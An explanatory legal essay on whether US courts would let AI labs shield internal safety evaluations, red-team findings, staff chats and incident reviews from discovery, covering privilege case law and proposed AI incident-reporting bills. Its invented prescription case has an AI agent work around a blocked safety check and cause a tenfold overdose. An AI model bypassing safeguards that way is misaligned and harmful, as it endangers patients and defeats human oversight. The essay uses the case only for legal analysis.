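# The Self-Critical Analysis Privilege and AI Labs' Internal Safety Reviews

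## What is the self-critical analysis privilege, and do US courts accept it?

The self-critical analysis privilege, which some judges call the self-evaluative privilege, is a contested rule of US evidence law. Where a court accepts it, an organisation can withhold confidential evaluations of its own failings from people who sue it. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C. first recognised it in 1970, for the minutes of a hospital's staff meetings. Since then employers, railways, airlines and manufacturers have claimed the privilege, with mixed results in the trial courts and very little success on appeal. AI companies now write similar documents, such as assessments of a model's dangers, memos on whether its safeguards are good enough, and reports from red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). Whether a lab could withhold these from a plaintiff depends first on how courts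 have ruled in the earlier cases.

### Discovery and privilege

American civil lawsuits have a stage before trial, called discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and give testimony. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally let a party ask for any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence, even if it could not be shown to a jury. Someone injured by a product can therefore demand the manufacturer's internal memos about it, and a memo that admits a fault may be the best evidence in the case.

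An evidentiary privilege lets its holder keep relevant information out of discovery and trial. The most familiar example in business is the attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. A related rule protects work product, which is material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. An opponent can usually get work product only by showing substantial need. A party can lose these protections by disclosing the material to outsiders, which lawyers call waiver.

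Neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection fits ordinary self-criticism very well. *Codifying Common Law* (Blander, 2013) explains that most courts confine work product to documents that respond to an event likely to cause a lawsuit, but many internal reviews are meant to prevent such events. And a safety engineer's report to a manager is not a request for legal advice. The self-critical analysis privilege would fill that gap.

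Congress has never written a general list of privileges for the federal courts. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, judges develop them case by case "in the light of reason and experience", unless the Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. In civil cases, however, state privilege law applies to any claim or defence that state law governs. A federal court therefore applies federal privilege law to a discrimination claim under a federal statute, but state privilege law to an ordinary negligence claim.

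### Bredice and the argument from candour

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), the administrator of Frank J. Bredice's estate sued for malpractice after he died at Doctors Hospital in 1966. She requested the minutes and reports of any hospital board or committee concerning his death. She also requested other reports on his treatment, including those the hospital had sent to its insurer. Judge Corcoran of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied both requests.

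The hospital had sent the insurance reports because of the lawsuit, so they were work product. Protecting the minutes required a new rule. The hospital held its review meetings because its accrediting body required medical staff to review their clinical work at least monthly, including selected deaths, complications and errors in diagnosis. Staff took part on the understanding that everything said would stay confidential. Corcoran thought the meetings could not survive without that understanding: "Constructive professional criticism cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension". He reasoned that doctors would keep quiet if they feared their suggestions would be used to denounce a colleague in a malpractice suit, and that patients would be worse off.

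So the minutes received a qualified privilege, which a court can set aside when the other side shows enough need. Corcoran required "exceptional necessity" and found that the plaintiff had not shown it, but did not say what would qualify. The appeals court affirmed in 1973 without an opinion, according to a case report in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995). The doctrine's founding opinion is therefore about three pages by one trial judge.

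Put as steps, the argument runs:

1. Candid internal reviews prevent deaths and injuries.
2. People review less candidly, or stop reviewing, if plaintiffs can read the results.
3. Disclosure therefore leads to harm that secrecy would have prevented.
4. That harm outweighs the loss to litigants who go without the evidence.
5. So courts should keep the reviews secret, except in cases of exceptional need.

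The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which is an empirical claim. Step 1 is also a factual claim, but few people dispute it. Step 4 is a value judgement, but it is hard to make without knowing how large the effect in step 2 is. Corcoran heard testimony from one doctor, cited no study, and stated as a certainty that disclosure would end the meetings. Later judges, both for and against the privilege, have also mostly relied on common sense when arguing about step 2.

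An influential 1983 note in the Harvard Law Review, which Blander summarises, broke step 2 into more specific effects. Disclosure might deter the analyst from investigating thoroughly, or at all, and might deter others from giving the analyst information. Besides fearing the plaintiff, the analyst fears that the boss may retaliate if the analysis causes the company to lose a lawsuit.

Corcoran also reasoned that what someone later thought of the treatment was irrelevant to whether it was negligent. This argument has not held up well. Blander calls it highly questionable, since a review written after a patient's death will almost certainly contain relevant evidence, even if only the names of the witnesses.

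### How far the trial courts took it

Courts soon extended the privilege beyond hospitals. In *Banks v. Lockheed-Georgia* (1971), a federal court in Georgia applied it to a defence contractor's assessment of its own equal-employment record. Other courts used it in a securities case and for academic peer review. In *Granger v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1987), a Pennsylvania federal court protected parts of a railway's accident report. Companies also wanted the privilege for environmental audits, the subject of Gish's *The self-critical analysis privilege and environmental audit reports*. In a 1994 environmental case, a federal judge likened the privilege to Rule 407, which stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence.

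Manufacturers' lawyers have made the same argument for product-safety reviews. The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2014) set out the criteria a party must meet to claim the privilege. *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, cites *Tice v. American Airlines* as a case in which a company persuaded a trial court to accept the privilege.

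Court rulings on the privilege are inconsistent. Lindsay and Solbakken (1999), in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, list 25 rulings by federal trial courts in New York, and label 12 as applying the privilege and 13 as declining to apply it. In most of the 13, the judges accepted that the privilege existed but found that the documents fell outside it. The essay defends the privilege (Lindsay was a federal magistrate judge), and its list is not a random sample. Still, the list shows that trial judges were willing to apply the privilege, but that companies could not be confident that it would protect them. Both rulings on accident reports in personal injury suits went against the company.

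Rulings on the privilege are inconsistent partly because, in many jurisdictions, a party cannot appeal a discovery order until the whole case is over. Even then, the appeals court defers to the trial judge's discretion, so there are few binding precedents. The law professor James Flanagan argued in 1983 that trial judges were using their ordinary power over discovery to protect sensitive papers when fairness seemed to require it, and that this should not count as a privilege. His account fits the New York rulings fairly well.

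### The Supreme Court's two signals

The Supreme Court has never ruled on the self-critical analysis privilege by name, but it has rejected a closely related privilege for academic peer reviews. In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor in its business school. Tung filed a charge of race, sex and national-origin discrimination with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which subpoenaed her tenure file and those of five male colleagues. The university withheld the confidential peer reviews and asked for a qualified privilege under Rule 501, which would have required the EEOC to show a particular need for the reviews, not just that they were relevant.

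In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for universities' peer review files. Congress had opened universities to discrimination claims in 1972 and had given the agency access to any relevant evidence, with no exception for peer review. Any proof of discrimination was likely to be in those files. The justices also saw no principled way to give universities a privilege but refuse one to publishers or law firms. In response to the university's separate First Amendment argument, Justice Blackmun addressed the claim that disclosure makes reviewers less candid. Some reviewers might become less candid, he wrote, but others might simply support their judgements with specific examples, in which case disclosure would improve the reviews.

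Many lower courts have read the decision as a general instruction to reject the self-critical analysis privilege. Lindsay and Solbakken think this is a mistake. They examine an earlier case, *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), in which the Court refused to protect an accounting firm's tax workpapers from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). That ruling relied on a statute giving the IRS broad power to demand records, and few private lawsuits involve anything comparable. One can distinguish the Pennsylvania case in the same way, since a statute also gave an agency a right to the evidence there. But this argument is limited, because the Court's worry about a flood of similar claims and its doubts about the loss of candour apply no matter who requests the documents.

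In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court created a new privilege for confidential communications between therapists and patients, and its reasoning is now the test for anyone who wants another. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, had shot and killed a man named Ricky Allen and afterwards attended about 50 counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The administrator of Allen's estate sued and wanted the social worker's notes, but the majority protected them. A new privilege must serve interests important enough "to outweigh the need for probative evidence", and the majority gave several reasons why this one did. Therapy depends on trust, the public benefits from mental health, and all 50 states and the District of Columbia already had some form of the privilege. Refusing it would also gain plaintiffs little, because without confidentiality patients would be unlikely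 to make damaging admissions in the first place.

The self-critical analysis privilege does poorly on this test. It has no comparable consensus among the states. It is also not obvious that companies would stop examining their own products if plaintiffs could read the findings, as patients might stop confiding in a therapist. The Supreme Court refused to let judges weigh the need for therapy notes case by case, because a privilege does little to reassure people who cannot predict whether a conversation will stay private. The self-critical analysis privilege has always been qualified in this way. The Harvard note raised a similar objection, that the more a plaintiff needs a document, the more likely it is to be the kind the privilege exists to protect. A version strong enough to encourage candour would have to be close to absolute, which is much more to ask of a court than a qualified privilege.

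### The federal appeals courts

Federal appeals courts tend to reject the particular claim without deciding whether the privilege exists. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall surveyed the earlier cases in a footnote to *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court for California and much of the West. She found that no circuit had either definitively denied the privilege or accepted it and defined its scope. In 1981, for instance, the Seventh Circuit refused the privilege to a hospital that a doctor was suing under antitrust law, because the peer review files were crucial to the doctor's case.

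Courts have been firmest in rejecting the privilege when the government wants the documents. In 1972 TRW, a credit reporting company, expected a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and sent internal auditors to its branches to check whether they were obeying credit reporting law. The FTC later subpoenaed the company's records. TRW produced more than 30,000 pages but withheld 167 audit reports and branch responses as self-evaluative. In *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.* (1980), the D.C. Circuit required TRW to hand them over. Judge McGowan wrote that, whatever the privilege's status in private lawsuits, courts had refused it "with apparent uniformity" to organisations resisting a government agency, and he cited rulings from the Second, Fourth and Eighth Circuits. The reasoning is that the privilege rests on the public interest, and the public also has a strong interest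 in investigations that a company cannot stall.

Twenty years later, the Fifth Circuit took the same approach in *In re Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company* (2000). After an explosion injured many people at a Louisiana alumina plant, the federal mine safety agency demanded documents related to a company committee that had studied the plant's pressure vessels since the late 1970s. The court declined to shield pre-accident documents from a government agency and said it did not need to decide whether the privilege should ever exist.

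### Dowling and the routine safety review

*Dowling* is the most important appellate decision for anyone who writes safety reviews, because it involved a private plaintiff seeking routine documents. Kevin Dowling, first mate of the cruise ship S.S. Independence, slipped on deck in December 1988 and badly hurt his back. He blamed oil leaking from a fitting that guides the mooring lines. Dowling asked for the minutes of the onboard safety committee's meetings over roughly the previous year. The company handed over heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings and claimed the privilege for the rest. The trial court upheld the claim, and a jury then found that the company had not been negligent.

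On appeal Hall set out what courts had generally required of a party claiming the privilege. Three of the elements came from the Harvard note, and Hall added the fourth:

1. The information comes from a critical examination that the organisation claiming the privilege made of itself.
2. It matters a good deal to the public that information of this kind keeps flowing freely.
3. Discovery would curtail that flow.
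4. The party prepared the document expecting it to stay confidential, and has in fact kept it so.

Many courts now use this list, including some that grant the privilege, even though the Ninth Circuit wrote it in a decision refusing the privilege. The Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege exists, it does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews from before an accident. It ordered a new trial and told the lower court to make the company produce the minutes.

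The judges' main reason was that companies will rarely stop such reviews, even without a privilege, because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger drives away customers and employees. Carmakers had kept testing their cars even after an internal cost memo exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The judges also doubted that safety reviews are usually secret, since there is little point in learning about a hazard on a ship and telling nobody. It may be unfair to use a damning report against an organisation that the government forced to write it, but this company had carried out its review voluntarily. A privilege would also have withheld minutes that could show what the company knew, whether it thought the leak was dangerous and whether it sent anyone to fix it. A privilege for manufacturers' safety reviews would make it nearly impossible to prove the malice that punitive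 damages require.

Hall wrote that the Ninth Circuit did not disagree with the *Granger* court's decision to protect the railway report, because fear of disclosure is more likely to stifle an honest account of what went wrong after an accident. A review before an accident is meant to prevent litigation, so the court thought it would be "perverse" to suppose that fear of litigation inhibits it.

This argument is persuasive about companies but less so about the people in them. A firm may have every reason to keep looking for hazards, but an engineer who has to write down that a part might fail can soften the wording or mention it only in conversation. The judges had no more data on this than Corcoran did in 1970. Trial courts have nonetheless followed their conclusion. In *Granberry v. Jet Blue Airways* (2005), for example, a federal judge applied the *Dowling* test and refused to protect an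 airline's reports on damaged equipment and station incidents.

The Ninth Circuit was blunter in *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. Mower* (2000). The railway had obtained an injunction to stop a former manager, Brent Mower, from revealing confidential information, including a 1989 study of occupational injuries that he was ready to describe to an Idaho court. One of the railway's fallback arguments was the self-critical analysis privilege. The judges threw out the injunction. In a footnote, they called the privilege "novel", said that their court had not recognised it, and reported finding no Oregon case that discussed it. They also stressed that privilege varies from state to state where state law governs a claim, so no single federal ruling could have given the railway what it wanted.

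### The states, and the line between fact and opinion

California, home to several leading AI labs, is among the states that reject the privilege. A state appeals court concluded in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) that California law does not recognise it, and the Ninth Circuit cited that decision in the same footnote. New York's courts have traditionally left creating new privileges to the legislature.

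New Jersey takes a middle position. Its lower courts took up the idea in the 1980s. Then, in *Payton v. New Jersey Turnpike Authority* (1997), an employee suing over sexual harassment asked for the minutes of the meeting her employer had held about her allegations. The state's supreme court recognized a public interest both in disclosure, which holds employers accountable for their procedures, and in secrecy, which helps witnesses to speak. It decided that self-critical analysis was not different enough from other confidential information to deserve a broad privilege. Trial judges could weigh the interests in each case and protect sensitive material by redacting documents, sealing them or ordering the parties to keep them confidential. According to Blander, the legislature gave hospitals much firmer protection by statute in 2004, but only for patient-safety reviews.

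The New Jersey cases also show that the privilege covers opinions but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery, a limit found almost everywhere it has any force. In *Wylie v. Mills* (1984), a court let a utility company withhold the evaluative parts of its report on a car accident but ordered it to hand over the factual parts. The Harvard note objected that fear of disclosure affects which facts people write down, as well as which opinions. Hospitals raised the same objection in a New Jersey case in 2004 but did not persuade the court. The line is also hard to draw in practice. A finding that a safeguard failed in a certain share of tests looks like a fact, but it depends on judgements about what to test and what counts as failure.

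### Lawyers in the room

Organisations that want to keep their reviews secret can claim attorney-client privilege, which is better established than the self-critical analysis privilege. San Diego County did so successfully in the Ninth Circuit in *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025). Frankie Greer had sued the county over serious injuries he suffered in its jail, and asked for the records of an internal board that reviews deaths in custody and other critical incidents. News organisations later sought to make the records public. The sheriff's chief legal adviser sat on the board, whose written purpose was to consult counsel about incidents that might lead to litigation. The majority treated advice on avoiding future liability as legal advice and held that the privilege protected the reports in full. Judge Koh, dissenting in part, pointed out that some of the reports recorded no lawyer as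 present, and would have ordered the county to produce the reports with the privileged passages redacted.

Setting up a board this way changes what it pays attention to. California's state auditor concluded in 2022 that the board's main concern appeared to be protecting the department from lawsuits rather than looking after prisoners' welfare. The board did not review natural deaths, about half of all deaths in custody, partly because they carried little legal risk. Of eighteen cases it did consider, six led to a substantive change in policy, procedure or training.

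## Could an AI lab keep its safety reviews out of a lawsuit today?

An AI lab probably could not rely on the self-critical analysis privilege today. As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on such a claim by an AI developer, so any prediction must rest on the older cases about hospitals, ships and railways. AI companies have fought over attorney-client privilege instead, with mixed results.

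An invented case helps to show where the claim would break down. A California lab releases an AI agent that clinics use to manage prescriptions. One day a safety check blocks a change that the agent is trying to make. The agent works around the check, a patient receives ten times the right dose, and she sues the lab for negligence. Her lawyers ask for four documents:

1. The evaluation report that the lab wrote before release, which records that the agent sometimes worked around blocked actions in testing.
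2. A staff chat about that finding on Slack, a workplace messaging platform.
3. The root-cause analysis that the lab wrote after the injury.
4. The drafts of the system card, the document that a lab publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks.

### The four documents

The table gives a rough assessment of each document under the four elements of the *Dowling* test, assuming a federal court is willing to apply it. The lab should be able to meet the public-interest element easily, since the public benefits when labs find dangerous behaviour, but the other three are harder to meet.

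| Document | Self-examination | Public interest | Discovery would curtail it | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Met | Met | Fails under *Dowling* | Doubtful if outsiders have seen it |
| Staff chat | Doubtful | Met | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Root-cause analysis | Met | Met | Arguable | Met if it stays inside the lab |
| System card drafts | Doubtful | Met | Doubtful | Fails for published text, doubtful for the rest |

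The evaluation report closely resembles the routine pre-accident safety reviews that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Dowling*. The lab tests every model before release and would do so without a privilege, because it needs to know whether the product works. The lab could reply that AI evaluators often look for behaviour that no customer has asked about, so it could quietly stop looking, whereas a ship's safety committee will always notice oil on the deck. That argument is reasonable, but the lab would need evidence for it. Even a sympathetic judge might treat the failure rates as facts and order the lab to produce them.

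People are probably more candid in chat than anywhere else, so the fear of disclosure is real. But a few engineers reacting to a result are not clearly conducting a critical self-examination, and a Slack channel that half the company can read is much less confidential than the hospital meetings in *Bredice*.

The root-cause analysis has the best chance, because *Dowling* left open the possibility of protecting accounts written after an accident. But other judges have refused to protect accident reports, and the lab has to find the cause to fix the agent, with or without the privilege.

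The lab's claim to privilege is weaker for drafts of the system card. The lab writes the card to inform the public, so it cannot have expected the published text to stay secret. The patient's lawyers will care more about the text that changed. If the lab wrote in an early draft that the agent "often" works around blocked actions, then changed this to "in rare cases" before publishing, the drafts are evidence of what the lab knew and what it chose to tell customers. The lab has some argument on confidentiality because it kept the deleted passages private, but editing a public document is not much like holding a hospital review meeting.

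### Changing the court

California does not recognise the privilege, so if the patient sues in state court there, the lab would need some other ground for withholding each document.

A federal court in California could hear the same injury claim if the patient lives in another state, but the result would be the same, because state privilege law follows a negligence claim into federal court. (Work product is an exception, because a federal procedural rule covers it in every federal case.)

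Now suppose the lab's shares fall after the incident and investors sue under federal securities law, claiming that the lab misled them about the agent's safety. Federal privilege law would apply, so the lab could at least argue for the privilege. In California, it would have to overcome *Dowling* and the later footnote in which the Ninth Circuit noted that it had never recognised the privilege. In New York, where trial judges have disagreed about the privilege, the root-cause analysis might get some protection, but the evaluation report and the drafts probably would not. The investors would have to prove what the lab knew when it made its public statements, and their need for that evidence can defeat a qualified privilege.

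This privilege very likely would not keep any of the four documents from a federal agency with a subpoena, because the appeals courts have consistently refused to apply it against government investigators.

### Publication and outside evaluators

The confidentiality requirement is becoming harder for labs to meet because they now show their safety work to outsiders who publish conclusions about it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

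METR published two reports on Anthropic in November. For the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its published risk report, along with other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

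OpenAI announced similar agreements that month with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Suppose the lab in the prescription case had shared its evaluation report on terms like these. Whatever the evaluator published is no longer confidential. For the rest, the lab could argue that the evaluators worked inside the company much as employees do, and that its right to redact shows it meant to keep the report private. The patient would answer that the evaluators are valuable because they are independent. Anthropic explains the arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable, with evaluators sharing evidence and reasoned conclusions on its behalf. A lab that invites outsiders to judge a test and publish their conclusions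 would have difficulty claiming that the test was confidential. No court is known to have decided the point, but the patient seems to have the better argument.

The reason for a redaction also matters. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That aim is to protect commercial secrets, rather than staff who criticise their employer's product. Courts commonly order companies to produce documents containing commercial secrets under a protective order, which limits who can see the documents and how they can use them.

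Outside evaluation could also help a plaintiff's lawyer decide what evidence to request. METR's assessment, for example, includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

### Running the review through lawyers

Because the self-critical analysis privilege is unreliable, companies often put a lawyer in charge of the review and claim attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. This is already normal in cybersecurity. Outside lawyers directed 49 percent of the investigations that the security firm CrowdStrike carried out in 2020, according to figures cited by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They argue that the practice makes the resulting records worse.

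Many documents serve both legal and business purposes. Most courts apply a primary-purpose test to these, under which attorney-client privilege covers a document only if legal advice was its dominant purpose. Work-product protection instead requires that the document was prepared in anticipation of litigation. In the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, the company must have been facing an actual claim, or a potential one after an event that could reasonably lead to a lawsuit. It must also show that it would not have produced essentially the same document without the prospect of litigation.

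An ordinary evaluation report is unlikely to meet either test. Engineers write it to decide whether a model is ready for release, which is a business purpose even if a lawyer also reads it. Nobody has been hurt yet when they write it, so no event has given them reason to anticipate a lawsuit.

*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, recommends that labs split their testing between two teams. One team tests the model's general performance, and the lab does not claim privilege for its work. The other, preferably hired by outside lawyers, tests for specific legal risks such as copyright infringement or discrimination in hiring. The second team's contract and reports should tie the testing to legal advice, and only employees who need the results should see them.

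They think that privilege would probably cover the second track, but they don't guarantee it, and they wrote before any court had ruled on red teaming. They also warn that a company that discloses even a summary to regulators or the public may lose protection for the underlying findings. The safest option they suggest is to disclose nothing. A lab that does this can hardly publish a detailed system card based on the same tests, or let an outside evaluator write about them.

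### Capital One

The bank Capital One lost a dispute over a lawyer-led review after a 2019 data breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Since 2015, it had had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant so that it could respond quickly to such an incident. The day after confirming the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the bank and its lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant, which would now work at the lawyers' direction and send them its report. The agreement listed the same services and payment terms as before.

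Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld a magistrate judge's order to hand it over (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). The bank had anticipated litigation, since lawsuits were clearly likely when Mandiant began work. But it could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the lawyers.

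The bank's payments to Mandiant also hurt its case. It had paid the retainer out of money for "business critical" expenses and relabelled later payments as legal costs. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, its board, its accountant and four regulators, which Trenga treated as evidence that the bank needed the report for ordinary business reasons.

Capital One complained that the ruling would force companies to bring in unfamiliar investigators during a crisis. Trenga replied that they could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. A court had already protected the lawyers' half of a two-track investigation after a breach at the retailer Target. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell accepts in *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) that this can work, but notes that investigators who already know a company's systems have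 advantages.

The root-cause analysis in the prescription case has the same weakness as Mandiant's report. The lab's engineers need to know why the agent bypassed the safety check, and they would write much the same analysis even if nobody had sued. The lab's lawyers could commission a second analysis about legal liability and might well keep it secret, but the patient could still obtain the engineers' version. Sullivan & Cromwell report that Capital One gave the plaintiffs material from two investigations by its own cybersecurity department.

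Lawyer-led reviews sometimes stay secret, as those of San Diego County's jail review board did in 2025. But that board said it meets to consult counsel, and few engineering teams could truthfully say the same.

### The OpenAI rulings

The closest rulings to the lab's evaluation report and staff chat come from the copyright litigation against OpenAI in a New York federal court, where authors and news publishers are suing over the company's training data. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims, including one over a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI argued that its staff and lawyers had made the spreadsheet after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, Wang still classed it as a business document because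 it had no privilege or confidentiality label and no comments from counsel, and two entries suggesting that someone contact a lawyer were not enough.

That ruling makes it harder to claim privilege for informal lawyer-directed red teaming. Red teams typically produce a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs, and a lawyer's instruction to create one did not make it privileged.

Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed Slack messages about "model safety and training" and about technical risks, because they were conversations between employees that revealed no legal advice. She let OpenAI withhold passages that recorded its lawyers' advice. The company's general counsel had ordered one channel created specifically for legal questions, but Wang reviewed its messages one by one and found that several were not privileged.

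Another channel concerned the deletion of books from Library Genesis, a library of pirated works. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes her finding that "counsel does not once weigh in". A lawyer's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". The staff chat in the prescription case would probably not be privileged either, apart from any messages that repeat a lawyer's advice. Forwarding the chat to a lawyer later would not help, because a communication has to be privileged when it is made.

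OpenAI did better on waiver. Its lawyers had told the plaintiffs in 2024 that it deleted two datasets of pirated books "due to their non-use". The company later claimed privilege over its reasons for the deletion, and in November 2025 Wang ruled that it had waived the privilege, partly by disclosing that explanation. District Judge Sidney Stein set her ruling aside in February 2026 (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). He reasoned that the explanation revealed no legal advice, so giving it could not waive protection for advice. He also found that OpenAI had not put its lawyers' advice at issue just by denying wilful infringement, though it would have done so by arguing that it believed in good faith that its conduct was legal.

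Stein's order would help the lab withhold some of its system card drafts. Publishing that an agent works around blocked actions should not expose a lawyer's separate memo about liability for that behavior. But the order protects only the legal advice. The patient can still ask for drafts that engineers wrote for each other, and she can question employees under oath about what the tests found, even if they learned it from a privileged report.

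A lab also can't easily keep its tests secret while using them in its defence. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in another copyright case, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. The judge accepted that the prompts used to investigate an AI model were work product, but held that a party planning to present the results through witnesses must also hand over the prompts and outputs those witnesses and investigators used, including the unsuccessful attempts. The lab in the prescription case could deny negligence and leave the patient to prove it. But its best defence is probably that it tested the agent carefully before release, and it would struggle to persuade a jury of that while withholding the evaluation report.

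## What protection have lawmakers and others proposed for AI incident reports and safety research?

Congress can create the protection that courts have mostly refused. A federal statute overrides Rule 501 and can bind state courts too, so it could protect a lab's documents even in California. Congress has already passed such protections for hospitals, lenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and one AI bill closely follows the infrastructure law. Other AI laws and bills keep some safety reports from the public but don't shield them from discovery in lawsuits.

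### Models in existing law

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses, including root-cause analyses, that a healthcare provider prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects and studies safety information. Plaintiffs and regulators generally cannot obtain these analyses. Medical records and other original records stay open to discovery, so a patient can still prove what happened. In a criminal case, a judge can examine the protected material privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime that prosecutors cannot reasonably get elsewhere.

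The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs the federal cybersecurity agency to write rules requiring companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious hacks within 72 hours. Once a company files a report, nobody can obtain it in discovery or use it as evidence, and the same goes for material the company created solely to prepare it. Governments generally cannot use information they obtained only through the report to regulate or punish the company. The company's ordinary logs are not protected.

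In 1996, Congress created a fair-lending privilege for self-tests, in which lenders check their own compliance. A lender might send people of different races to ask about the same loan and compare how staff treat them. The privilege lets the lender withhold the results, including the data, from government agencies and private plaintiffs. But if the test shows a likely violation, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege. It also loses the privilege if it publishes the results or relies on them in its defence. Of the three statutes, this is the closest to the self-critical analysis privilege, because it protects the test itself and not just a report to someone else.

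### The AI Incident Reporting Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had happened. They could file before they had all the facts and add more later. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

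Reportable events include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or safeguards, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the discovery of dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons development. Developers would not have to report misbehaviour that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, unless it indicated how the model would behave in deployment.

If Commerce had designated the model in the prescription case, the lab would have to report the overdose, because the agent got around a safety check in real use. It is less clear whether the lab would have to report the earlier test results. The lab would have to judge whether they indicated what the agent would do in a clinic, and it would have an interest in deciding that they did not.

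Similar exceptions have caused trouble in data-breach law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research on states that exempted encrypted data from their reporting rules. Companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1 percent.

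The bill also covers near misses, but only if the developer's own safeguards played no part in preventing the harm. Suppose a lab accidentally leaves its model weights on an unsecured server and nobody finds them. The lab would have to report this if theft was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to the public. If the lab's monitoring caught the mistake in time, the near-miss clause would not apply. This limits the number of reports, but the government would learn less about which safeguards work.

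The main protection, section 2(d)(4)(A), would bar anyone from obtaining a report in discovery or using it as evidence in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. It would also cover anything "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report". It has no exception for a plaintiff with an exceptional need, so a lab could rely on it in advance, which it cannot do with a qualified privilege.

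Read literally, the clause would also stop the lab from using its own report in its defence. It covers only cases against the developer, so if the patient sued only the clinic, the clause would not stop her from demanding the report from the lab.

A separate clause says that filing a report does not waive any existing privilege. This removes one of the risks lawyers have warned labs about in sharing red-team findings with regulators. The clause does not create any new privilege.

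### What "sole purpose" leaves out

The words "sole purpose" would leave most of the documents a plaintiff would want unprotected. Engineers would write the root-cause analysis partly to repair the agent, so reporting would not be its sole purpose, even if the lab attached a copy to its report. The patient could not get the copy that went to Commerce, but she could probably get the one in the engineers' files. The evaluation report and the staff chat existed before there was anything to report, and the lab wrote the system card drafts for publication. The protection would therefore cover only the report itself, its drafts, and messages about what to put in it.

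This test is harder to pass than the one Capital One failed, since a lab could lose protection for a document just because it had a second use.

If the lab wrote a separate analysis for Commerce and withheld it from the engineers repairing the agent, those engineers would not see the document in which the lab could most safely be candid.

The bill would protect less material than the privilege in *Bredice*, because it covers only the report and its supporting papers, not the review itself. Unlike the privilege, it would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information from the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

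Despite this ban, Commerce could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, and any agency could use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The second exception is hard to distinguish from regulation. If a report showed that an agent was ignoring dosage limits and an agency ordered the lab to withdraw the agent, the lab could object that the order was regulation, and the agency could reply that it was preventing a risk.

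The bill also preserves liability that someone can prove with information "obtained independently of the report". The patient would have little trouble meeting this condition, since she would never see the report. A federal agency might have difficulty, because the bill does not settle whether evidence is independent if the report led investigators to it. For example, if Commerce shared the report with the Federal Trade Commission, which then subpoenaed the logs described in it, the lab could argue that the logs were not independent evidence.

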